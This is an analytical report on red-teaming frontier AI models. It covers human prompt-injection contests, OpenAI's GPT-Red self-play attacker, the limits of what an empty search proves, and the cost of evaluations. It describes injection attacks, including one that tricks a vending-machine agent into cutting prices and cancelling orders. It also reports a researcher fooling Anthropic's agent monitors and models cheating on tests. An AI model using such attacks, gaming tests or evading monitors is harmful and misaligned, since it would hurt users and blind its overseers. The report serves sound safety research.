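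The limit of 25 tries is also artificial, because a determined person would keep going. If every try had the same independent chance of working, 250 tries would raise the 11% to 68%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because testers run out of new ideas and their tries are therefore not independent.

Most importantly, people learn from earlier attempts, whereas the simulated attackers started afresh on every request. A person who finds an attack that works will try it on the next request and may tell others about it. Panfilov and colleagues list this difference among the limits of their study, and contests with human testers give an idea of how much it matters.

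### What a crowd of testers found

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 published defenses. Some protect against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and others against prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and spent more effort on them, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

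The study included an online contest with over 500 participants, ten models and five of the defenses. Participants wrote text that an AI agent would come across during an ordinary office or travel task, and tried to make the agent carry out a different task for the attacker. They did not know which model they faced or whether a defense was active. The top seven shared $14,600, including $8,000 for first place, and the shortest working attack in each challenge earned another $200. Shorter attacks also scored higher, so participants had a reason to keep looking for new ones after they had succeeded.

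For 29 combinations of task, model and defense, the researchers could compare people with an automated search:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 combinations broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best single participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries each | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29, and the search beat two of them. The top line also compares a crowd with a single run of a program, which could not start over after a bad beginning. So the contest is good evidence that a large group of people finds failures that one automated search misses, but weak evidence that a person is a better attacker than a program. The automated attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) has since beaten human testers on data from a later contest.

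The crowd's perfect record is consistent with the capability-gap formula. The formula gives each tester a 0.7% chance of success against a target at 0.99. If 500 testers each had that chance independently, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them succeeded. Real testers are unlikely to be fully independent, because they know many of the same tricks and may all miss the same failure, but the calculation shows why a forecast for one person with 25 tries can be much more pessimistic than the results of a contest.

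It also shows that averages can be misleading. With three of the defenses, only 0.2% to 1.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini, yet somebody got through in all 29 combinations. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without a certain filter and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and what they had already learned.

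### Are more capable models harder for people to break?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025 in which people attacked 22 models from the main developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, capability, measured this way, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

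A second contest had almost the same result. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The correlation between GPQA score and the share of attempts that worked was −0.31, so capability again explained about 10% of the variation, and with 13 models the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but 8.5% of attempts worked on the first and 4.8% on the second. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the success rate did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% to 1.0% to 0.5%.

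A newer version of a model can be easier to attack than the one before it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one simple kind of automated attack worked in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% of attempts on its successor, Fable 5.1.

These results seem to conflict with those of Panfilov and colleagues, but the two sets of models covered very different ranges of ability. The simulated study used models ranging from some that barely beat random guessing to OpenAI's o3, while most of the contest models were close to the frontier of their time. A narrow range of ability weakens any correlation between ability and resistance to attack, and makes differences in safety training matter more. The contests therefore show that general ability is a poor guide to how well a leading model resists human testers, but they leave open whether testers would fail against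 a model far more capable than they are.

Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, draws a similar conclusion from experience in *State of Jailbreaks*. The large improvements in preventing harmful answers came from targeted investment, such as separate programs that watch for harmful conversations, though Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving such answers. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse, and over 7 hours for another system released six months later. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests, for every system they had tested, including these two. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest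 ChatGPT in about six hours.

Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant's 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks mostly transferred from more robust models to less robust ones. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of the attacks collected from one of the weakest models worked on Opus. Testers who rely on attacks that worked on older, weaker models may therefore find nothing in a stronger one, and they have to search the stronger model itself. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers continued this search by repeating the contest several times up to August 2026, and a larger public challenge with prizes has followed.

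### What does it mean when testers find nothing?

So far, skilled testers have usually found failures. When their attacks rarely or never succeed, safety decisions are harder, because the model may be safer or the testers may not be capable enough to find its failures. A wider capability gap makes both explanations more likely, since a more capable model may follow its safety rules better and also be harder to trick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially if the red team had limited access or resources.

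Both explanations have been right in known cases. The early Llama models resisted the study's attacks even when the attackers were much more capable, as one would expect of models that are safer against that kind of attack. The 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* had looked safe because the earlier tests were weak. For one of them, the reported attack success rate was 2%, and a stronger search raised it to 96%.

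The scoring method can also produce a low attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) compares eight ways of judging whether an answer is harmful, using the same answers from two models. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for quantitative tests. A falling rate can be read as progress only if the scoring has stayed the same.

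Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much an empty search should count. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptable model. After *n* independent searches that find nothing,

new odds that the model is unsafe = old odds × ((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ

In one of Kaur's examples, a search has a 90% chance of finding a failure if the model is unsafe (*q*₁) and a 10% chance if it is safe (*q*₀). Starting from even odds, an empty search lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If models become too capable for the tester and the two rates fall to 15% and 5%, an empty search lowers that chance only to 47%, though the tester's report would read the same.

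Extra attempts help less than they seem to. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one search, so *n* is 1. Large fixed test sets provide more independent attempts, but only on the kinds of prompts they contain. If 520 independent prompts produce no failure, the failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57%, but a better attacker could still find failures with other prompts.

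The most direct way to tell whether a model is safer or its testers are weak is to measure *q*₁. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same search on a model known to be unsafe. If the testers miss the known problem, their failure to find one in the new model is weak evidence that it is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. The control should be about as capable as the new model, because testers who can find a planted flaw in a weak model may still miss one in a strong model.

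Evaluators can also test the same model with attackers of different strengths. If the attack success rate rises from 1% to 5% to 15% with stronger attackers or larger teams, an even stronger attacker would probably find more failures, and the first low figure mostly reflected the first attacker's limits. If the rate stays near zero across a wide range of attackers, that is better evidence that the model is safer, at least against the kinds of attack they used.

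More information can partly make up for a lack of ability. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated search beat one defense 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend giving human testers the details of every defense. Testers without those details may miss failures that the model already has.

Finally, a developer can keep a copy of the model and let later, stronger attackers try again. The results for the old model are clear, but they usually come after the developer has decided to release it. The positive control is more useful before release, and AISI's team will need one the first time it attacks a new system for days without finding a way in.

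## Can AI systems take over the red-teaming?

AI models improve much more from one year to the next than the human testers who attack them. A developer that uses an AI system as the attacker can rebuild it from each new model, which keeps the capability gap between attacker and target small. Such an attacker can also run thousands of searches at once.

The largest attempt so far is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026. It specialises in prompt injections, and OpenAI uses it both to test new models and to produce attacks for them to train on. In the announcement, *GPT-Red*, OpenAI said that exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run and produce too few examples for training. OpenAI's paper, also called *GPT-Red*, adds that a model trained on a small collection of attacks quickly learns those attacks but stays vulnerable to others.

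Earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. Prompt injection was especially hard to automate. Jailbreaks all aim at roughly the same thing, an unsafe answer, but an injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) explains that no single grading program can therefore recognise success at all of these goals. By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to search for attacks on its browser agent, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In this method, a model tries many things and training strengthens whatever earned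 a reward.

### Training the attacker and its targets together

GPT-Red was trained through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which two sides improve by competing. One side is an attacker and the other is a group of defenders, all of them language models. Each round of training has seven steps.

1. **Choose a situation.** The training program picks a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders. Most situations are ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to train its products, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code.
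2. **Choose an entry point and a goal.** The entry point is a place where text from outside could reach the defender, such as a single search result. The goal might be to get private (simulated) data sent to a stranger.
3. **Let the attacker practise.** The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final attack, and only that one counts.
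4. **Check that the attack is valid.** Ordinary programs and language models do the checking. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. **Run the attack.** The program puts the text in the chosen place, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. **Compute the rewards.** The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
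7. **Update both models.**

In simplified form, the rewards are

attacker's reward = *v* × *s*

defender's reward = (1 − *s*) × *t*

where *v* is 1 if the attack is valid, *s* is 1 if it succeeds, *t* is 1 if the defender completes the user's task, and each is otherwise 0. The factor *t* matters because a defender that never opened an email would be immune to attacks by email, and useless. With *t* in the formula, that defender earns nothing.

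The validity check limits the attacker to what a real attacker could do. For example, someone who owns a web page can change its text but not how the victim's search tool works. Without the check, the attacker could earn rewards by editing parts of the system that no outsider can reach. GPT-Red also had some training on jailbreaks, for which OpenAI added two more filters. One rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, and the other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

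In exercises where the defender had to obey a fixed rule, attackers still commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which the grading program counted a reasonable reply as a violation. Some of an attacker's successes in training therefore come from grading errors, and a developer has to read a sample of the successes to estimate how many.

In the first experiments, the attacker faced only one defender and often settled on a narrow class of tricks, because a trick that beats the only opponent earns the full reward every time. The researchers solved this by adding many defenders, including some that were very resistant to particular kinds of attack, so the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which means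 the attacker had adapted them to their targets.

Training both the attacker and the defender matters too. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but worse at beating others. In self-play, later versions of the attacker beat almost every version of the defender, old or new, more often than earlier versions did. Defenders in self-play also improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders that trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could practise on them before submitting.

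OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 products, and the researchers call it the largest published safety training run of this kind. Few organisations besides the largest developers could afford to repeat it.

### How good an attacker is it?

To compare AI attackers with people, the researchers rebuilt the scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. They replaced the human attacks with new ones written by AI attackers and used GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans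 when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target. It did much better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still.

The 13% figure for humans probably understates what the contestants achieved together. The paper reports these results as average success rates, and GPT-5.5 could match the humans with one blind attempt, so the figure seems to describe a typical human attack rather than the best one found for each scenario. The best attacks can succeed far more often than typical ones, as they did in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. GPT-Red is clearly better than an average contestant at writing this kind of attack, but it may not be better than several hundred people pooling their best ideas.

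GPT-Red's practice tool can also give it a full record of what the target did and the probability the target assigned to each word, details that an outsider attacking a finished product would rarely get. This access makes GPT-Red a less realistic stand-in for a criminal but a better tester, because a developer wants to find as many failures as possible before a criminal does.

A second test used ten tasks outside GPT-Red's training. In each, the attacker had to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data. The attacker could choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next, as a person would. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each made three runs. They progressed at about the same rate on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled and GPT-Red kept going. Ten tasks against a small model is a limited test, but the comparison is fair. Both attackers had the same tools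 and GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, so the difference must come from GPT-Red's extra training.

In the third test, GPT-Red attacked a real AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red was given a description of the system and practised on a simulation first. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that attacks GPT-Red develops in a simulation can work on a live system.

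### GPT-5.6 after training on the attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and tested the trained model. Some tests used direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red looks for new attacks in the contest's scenarios | The scenarios | Under 4% of attempts work |
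| GPT-Red makes direct injections | The settings | 0.05% of attempts work |
| Attacks and tasks kept out of training | The strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, several datasets, and all coding tasks for agents | Resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| OpenAI replays the human attacks from the contest | The attacks | Resists all of them, after the correction of one grading error |

The third row looks much worse than the others partly because OpenAI measured how often each attack worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the test sets also contain ambiguous cases and grading errors that make a score of 100% impossible. The coding result is the most informative, because GPT-5.6 resisted most of those attacks even though its training included none like them. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for older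 models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6.

A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests or by doing less. OpenAI tested for this and found that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities had not declined.

The first two rows give the share of attempts that worked, which understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, at least one of 50 attempts on the same scenario would work 87% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, but an agent that could be attacked successfully on 4% of attempts would not be safe to leave alone with a company's email. But OpenAI ran these tests without the filters and monitoring that surround its products, so a real attacker would find it harder than GPT-Red did.

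A more basic problem is that the defender trained last, whereas Nasr and colleagues recommend that the attacker adapt last. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could still revise its drafts during the test, but it had never trained against GPT-5.6.

This can make progress look greater than it is. Suppose a model has 100 distinct failures, and its automated attacker can find 80 of them. Training on the attacks removes 76 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20. The attacker now finds 4 failures, a drop of 95%. But the model still has 20 failures, including 16 that the attacker cannot find, so the actual drop is 80%. The share of failures the attacker can find has fallen from 80% to 20%, although it has not become any worse at attacking.

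GPT-Red's record against GPT-5.1 can serve as the positive control that Kaur recommends. But GPT-5.1 had not trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the record does not apply to a model that has. A better control would be a copy of GPT-5.6 with a new weakness deliberately added. Better still, OpenAI could train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and see how far the success rate rises.

### Does the process feed itself?

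OpenAI expects each round of this work to make the next one stronger, and calls the process a "flywheel". Training against a more robust model makes the next attacker stronger, and that attacker then produces better training material for the next model.

There is some evidence that AI systems can take over red-teaming. OpenAI had been training earlier versions of GPT-Red for six months and had used them on each new production model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-Red succeeded less often against each new model. One early version discovered a new kind of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

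But OpenAI also increased the computing power for each attacker, and its general models improved over the same months. Either change could have made the attackers stronger without tougher opponents. The small experiments that compared self-play with fixed attackers separate these causes better and support OpenAI's account, but they each cover a training run rather than several generations of models.

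The process could also slow down as the defender becomes more robust. An attacker learns from the attempts that earn a reward, and a very robust defender leaves few of them. At a success rate of 4%, a thousand attempts give about 40 successes to learn from. At 0.05%, they give an average of 0.5, and 61% of such batches would contain none. The attacker can still learn from older, weaker defenders, and the detailed feedback in its practice tool helps it tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Even so, it would need more and more computing power to find each new failure. That would be good for the defender if real attackers had the same difficulty, but they may not if they use ideas that the automated attacker never tries.

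The process also improves only what it can reward. GPT-Red succeeds with prompt injections because a program can often check the result, for example whether a file reached the wrong address. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. GPT-Red also tests only safeguards, so even a perfect result would not support an inability argument.

### When the tester is related to the model

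GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and tested GPT-5.5's successor. Models from one developer share much of their training data and methods, so they may also share weaknesses. If both models fail to recognise a situation as dangerous, the attacker will not use it in a test and the target will not guard against it.

The clearest evidence on shared errors comes from models that judge other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, compared language models by how much their mistakes overlap. It found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In one test, Google's Gemma 2 27B judged about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models, five of them from its own family. The study tested how models judge answers, not how they search for attacks, so it does not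 prove that GPT-Red misses what GPT-5.6 misses. But it suggests that using another company's model as the attacker would only partly solve the problem.

Shared errors reduce the value of a second tester. If two testers each miss a share *m* of a model's failures, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two testers each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second tester adds nothing. A thousand copies of the same attacker have highly correlated misses, so running more of them helps much less than adding one tester with a different approach. A person who finds fewer failures than GPT-Red can still be worth employing if they find ones that GPT-Red misses.

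Language models also act as judges in GPT-Red's training, checking whether some attacks are valid and giving the attacker feedback. Suppose neither the judge nor the defender classifies a subtle leak of private data as a failure. The attacker then gets no credit for causing such a leak and learns to try other attacks, while the defender never learns to prevent it. After enough rounds, the failure would be missing from the attacks, the training material and the test results. Where possible, checks by ordinary programs reduce this risk.

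One advantage of red-teaming with a close relative of the target model is that the relative can draw on information about the target's habits. For example, the attack that imitates a model's reasoning depends on information about what such reasoning looks like. That attack worked on a wide range of models, and another research group discovered it independently at about the same time, so this finding, at least, was not limited to one model family.

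It is hard to say how much the family connection matters for GPT-Red overall, because apart from the vending machine, OpenAI's published tests target only its own GPT models. Trying GPT-Red on other companies' models, and their attackers on GPT-5.6, would show whether each attacker finds failures that the others miss. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals cannot use it, which is sensible but makes such an exchange harder.

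### What people still did

Writing attacks is only one part of red-teaming. OpenAI's staff first had to decide which kinds of failure GPT-Red would look for, which goals an attacker might have, and where the attacker's text could enter. They assumed, for example, that an attacker could change one tool's output or a few unimportant files, but not the file in which a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. GPT-Red's results would not apply to a real attacker who found a way to change that file. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. GPT-Red searches within the scenarios it is given, though some other automated auditors invent their own.

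General-purpose models do not yet seem good at deciding what to test. In one trial, Kinniment and colleagues had models design evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, while another account described the best of them as borderline useful.

The result may not last. The models in METR's trial had no special training for the job, and GPT-Red shows how much such training can improve a model that starts as an average attacker. But OpenAI could train GPT-Red because it could check millions of attacks automatically. In METR's trial, the only measure of a good evaluation was an expert's opinion, which is slow to collect. Newsroom America makes the same point about research in general, that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to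 confirm. Experts can also be wrong about an unfamiliar design, and it may take months of use to find out whether an evaluation catches anything.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. A red-teamer needs all three to attack a whole organisation rather than one entry point in one conversation. Models have improved since then, so the finding is a better guide to which skills lag than to how good models are at them now.

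The same report gives an example of what a skilled person can contribute. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, without being given a list of entry points or a program to score each attempt. However, METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The tester therefore found weaknesses before models could exploit them, which gave Anthropic time to fix them.

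People and automated attackers can also work together. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or general guidance about strategy, so a person with a new idea can describe it and leave GPT-Red to try hundreds of variations. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

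## How many people and how much time does testing take?

GPT-Red can write thousands of attacks, but attacking is only one part of an evaluation. Somebody also has to write the threat model, build the tasks, time human experts on them, read the transcripts (step-by-step records of what the model did) and decide what the results mean. People still do most of this work, and much of it gets harder as models improve.

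*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups of human red-teamers: hired professionals, contractors from outsourcing firms, crowdworkers paid per task, and unpaid volunteers. Most crowdworkers and volunteers can judge whether a chatbot's reply is insulting, but few can judge whether a plan for growing a virus would work, so tests of dangerous abilities depend on a smaller and more expensive group of specialists.

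Evaluators often have to build a test before they can run it. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the evaluator Chowdhury describes a client in the car industry who worried that an AI system would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that risk, so the evaluators had to design a test for it. Security tests can also require expensive information. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty.

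One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the model would pass any test made up of flaws it had already found, so the test couldn't show the limit of the model's ability.

Uplift trials also need a comparison group that works without the AI system, and this group becomes harder to recruit as the system becomes more useful. In METR's follow-up to its trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. The remaining data probably understated the benefit of AI.

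More staff may not help much with interpreting the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw a great deal of private information, but much of it had several plausible explanations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

### A time-horizon evaluation, step by step

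METR says its staff begin measuring a model's time horizon by setting up access and learning how the model behaves. For an unreleased model, they have to control who can use it and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in its interface. For a model with downloadable weights, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because some of METR's tasks are private.

The staff then choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small development set of tasks, so that the model doesn't fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Next, they start six runs of each task in a larger, separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. These should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some of them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

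When the runs are finished, staff check whether the model was given enough tokens (the units of text it processes). Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the final scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The runs take only about a day when nothing breaks, so faster computers would not shorten the process much.

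Reviewers' decisions can also greatly affect the result. The estimated time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

New models come out about as fast as one such team can test them. Cotra points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If six developers each released a major model every ten weeks, a new one would appear about every 12 days.

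METR published results at a similar pace, adding eight models to its chart between 3 February and 8 May 2026, or one every 12 days. Evaluations that take one to two weeks each, done one at a time, would produce results at about that rate. METR still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It says it has limited capacity and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

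Maintaining the tests takes time too. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, changed 53, removed 15 and measured 14 older models again.

### What automation saves

Part of this work is already automated. METR has improved its automated monitors, which check for cheating and deliberate underperformance. It has also released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and reports that at least one government unit uses it. Zhang and colleagues write that automated red-teaming also spares people from reading large amounts of disturbing material.

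But an automated monitor also makes mistakes that people have to correct. Zhang and colleagues compare red-teaming to content moderation on social media, where automated systems wrongly flag acceptable posts and can leave moderators with more to read. They drew on earlier research with moderators and did not measure red-teamers' workloads, so the comparison shows how automation could add work but not how often it does.

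Suppose, as an invented example, that a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs. A monitor catches 45 of those and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest runs, leaving reviewers 140 runs to check. If two people spend half an hour each on every flagged run, they need 140 hours in total, compared with 1,000 hours to check every run, but the monitor misses five cases of cheating. To catch 49 of the 50, the monitor might have to flag 285 honest runs, which would raise the reviewers' time to 334 hours. As models get better at hiding what they do, reviewers will have to accept more false alarms to catch the same share of cheating.

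Automation can also affect how people learn the job. Zhang and colleagues observe that content moderators build expertise over time, for example in recognising terrorist material. If software handles all the easy cases, new reviewers will have fewer chances to practise before they face the hard ones. The researchers suggest using automation to train people and to produce many variations of attacks that experts have written.

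### What a human baseline costs

Reviewers have to read new transcripts for every model, but a human baseline can be reused for as long as the task stays in use. Once METR has timed people on a two-hour task, it can give the same task to every later model. But short tasks soon become too easy for new models, and longer tasks take more of people's time to baseline.

The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that experts earn $100 an hour and work 40 hours a week. METR averages only the successful attempts, so the table also shows the cost of getting three successes if half of all attempts fail and the failures take as long.

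| | 16-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one attempt | 2 days | 4 weeks |
| Cost of three attempts | $4,800 | $48,000 |
| Cost of three successes, if half of attempts fail | $9,600 | $96,000 |
| Cost of three successes on each of 50 tasks | $480,000 | $4.8 million |

METR's operating budget was $8.2 million in 2025, according to *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, its profile on Impala, a website about nonprofits. Baselines for fifty 160-hour tasks would cost well over half of that.

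The 300 attempts would also take 48,000 hours in total, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Fifty experts working in parallel would need 24 weeks. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would almost triple before the experts finished. Few skilled professionals can take half a year away from their normal jobs, and those who can may not be typical of their field.

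Evaluators often estimate how long people need for very long tasks instead of timing them. For these estimates, METR uses experts' guesses or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Among tasks of eight hours or more, the share with measured human times fell from 43% (6 of 14) in METR's first suite to 16% (5 of 31) in Time Horizon 1.1.

Random errors in the estimated human times do less harm than a shared bias, because they partly cancel out when some experts guess too high and others too low. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in these times, the confidence intervals of the models' horizons became only 14% wider. But estimates for very long projects could easily share a bias. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, and if METR's experts do the same, the longest tasks are harder than their estimated times indicate.

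Some safety tests don't need a human baseline. Whether a model can take over a certain network, for example, doesn't depend on how long a person would need to do it. Evaluators need human times mainly to compare tasks and to predict when models will manage harder ones. They could save money by timing people on a small sample of long tasks and using the rest only to see whether models succeed.

### Days instead of weeks

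Outside evaluators often have less time than METR's procedure requires. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they had far less time than they used to for studying a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers, and it limits how much they can use the model. If such a limit cut a team to a tenth of its normal speed, METR's one day of runs would take ten days, and the model might be public before anyone had read the transcripts.

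Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed these problems on the arrangement being voluntary. Companies don't have to let outsiders test unreleased models, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute for AI auditing, similarly told Fortune (2026) in January that companies "kind of write their own rules" for outside testing.

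Testers' access to models varies. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

Evaluators could relieve the time pressure by not tying tests to release dates. METR did this for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which studied four companies' internal models. It thinks repeating such a study periodically is a more promising way to assess the risk of misalignment than testing each model on release. Evaluators could then plan their work months ahead, but a new model might go untested until the next study. The study was also a large project that drew on eight open-ended challenge tasks, several benchmarks, private information from the companies and the weeks a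 researcher spent inside Anthropic.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants testing to begin during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm inside the company. This would give evaluators more time before release but also more to test, since they would have to examine several unfinished versions of each model.

Most of these plans require more staff. METR's head, posting as elizabethbarnes, called growing the team the main constraint on its work and said that recruiting depends partly on fundraising because AI companies pay so much. METR accepts no money from those companies, though it uses free tokens from them. Its 2025 revenue was $13.6 million, $5.4 million more than its operating budget, which suggests that finding the right people was at least as hard as raising the money to pay them.

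Governments can employ evaluators directly. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute already described its team as one of the largest of its kind in the world. Even so, its Zero Energy range took five months to build and no longer limits the newest models.

### Six companies need auditors by 31 December

Demand for evaluators is about to rise. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House announced the dates on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to find auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says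 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

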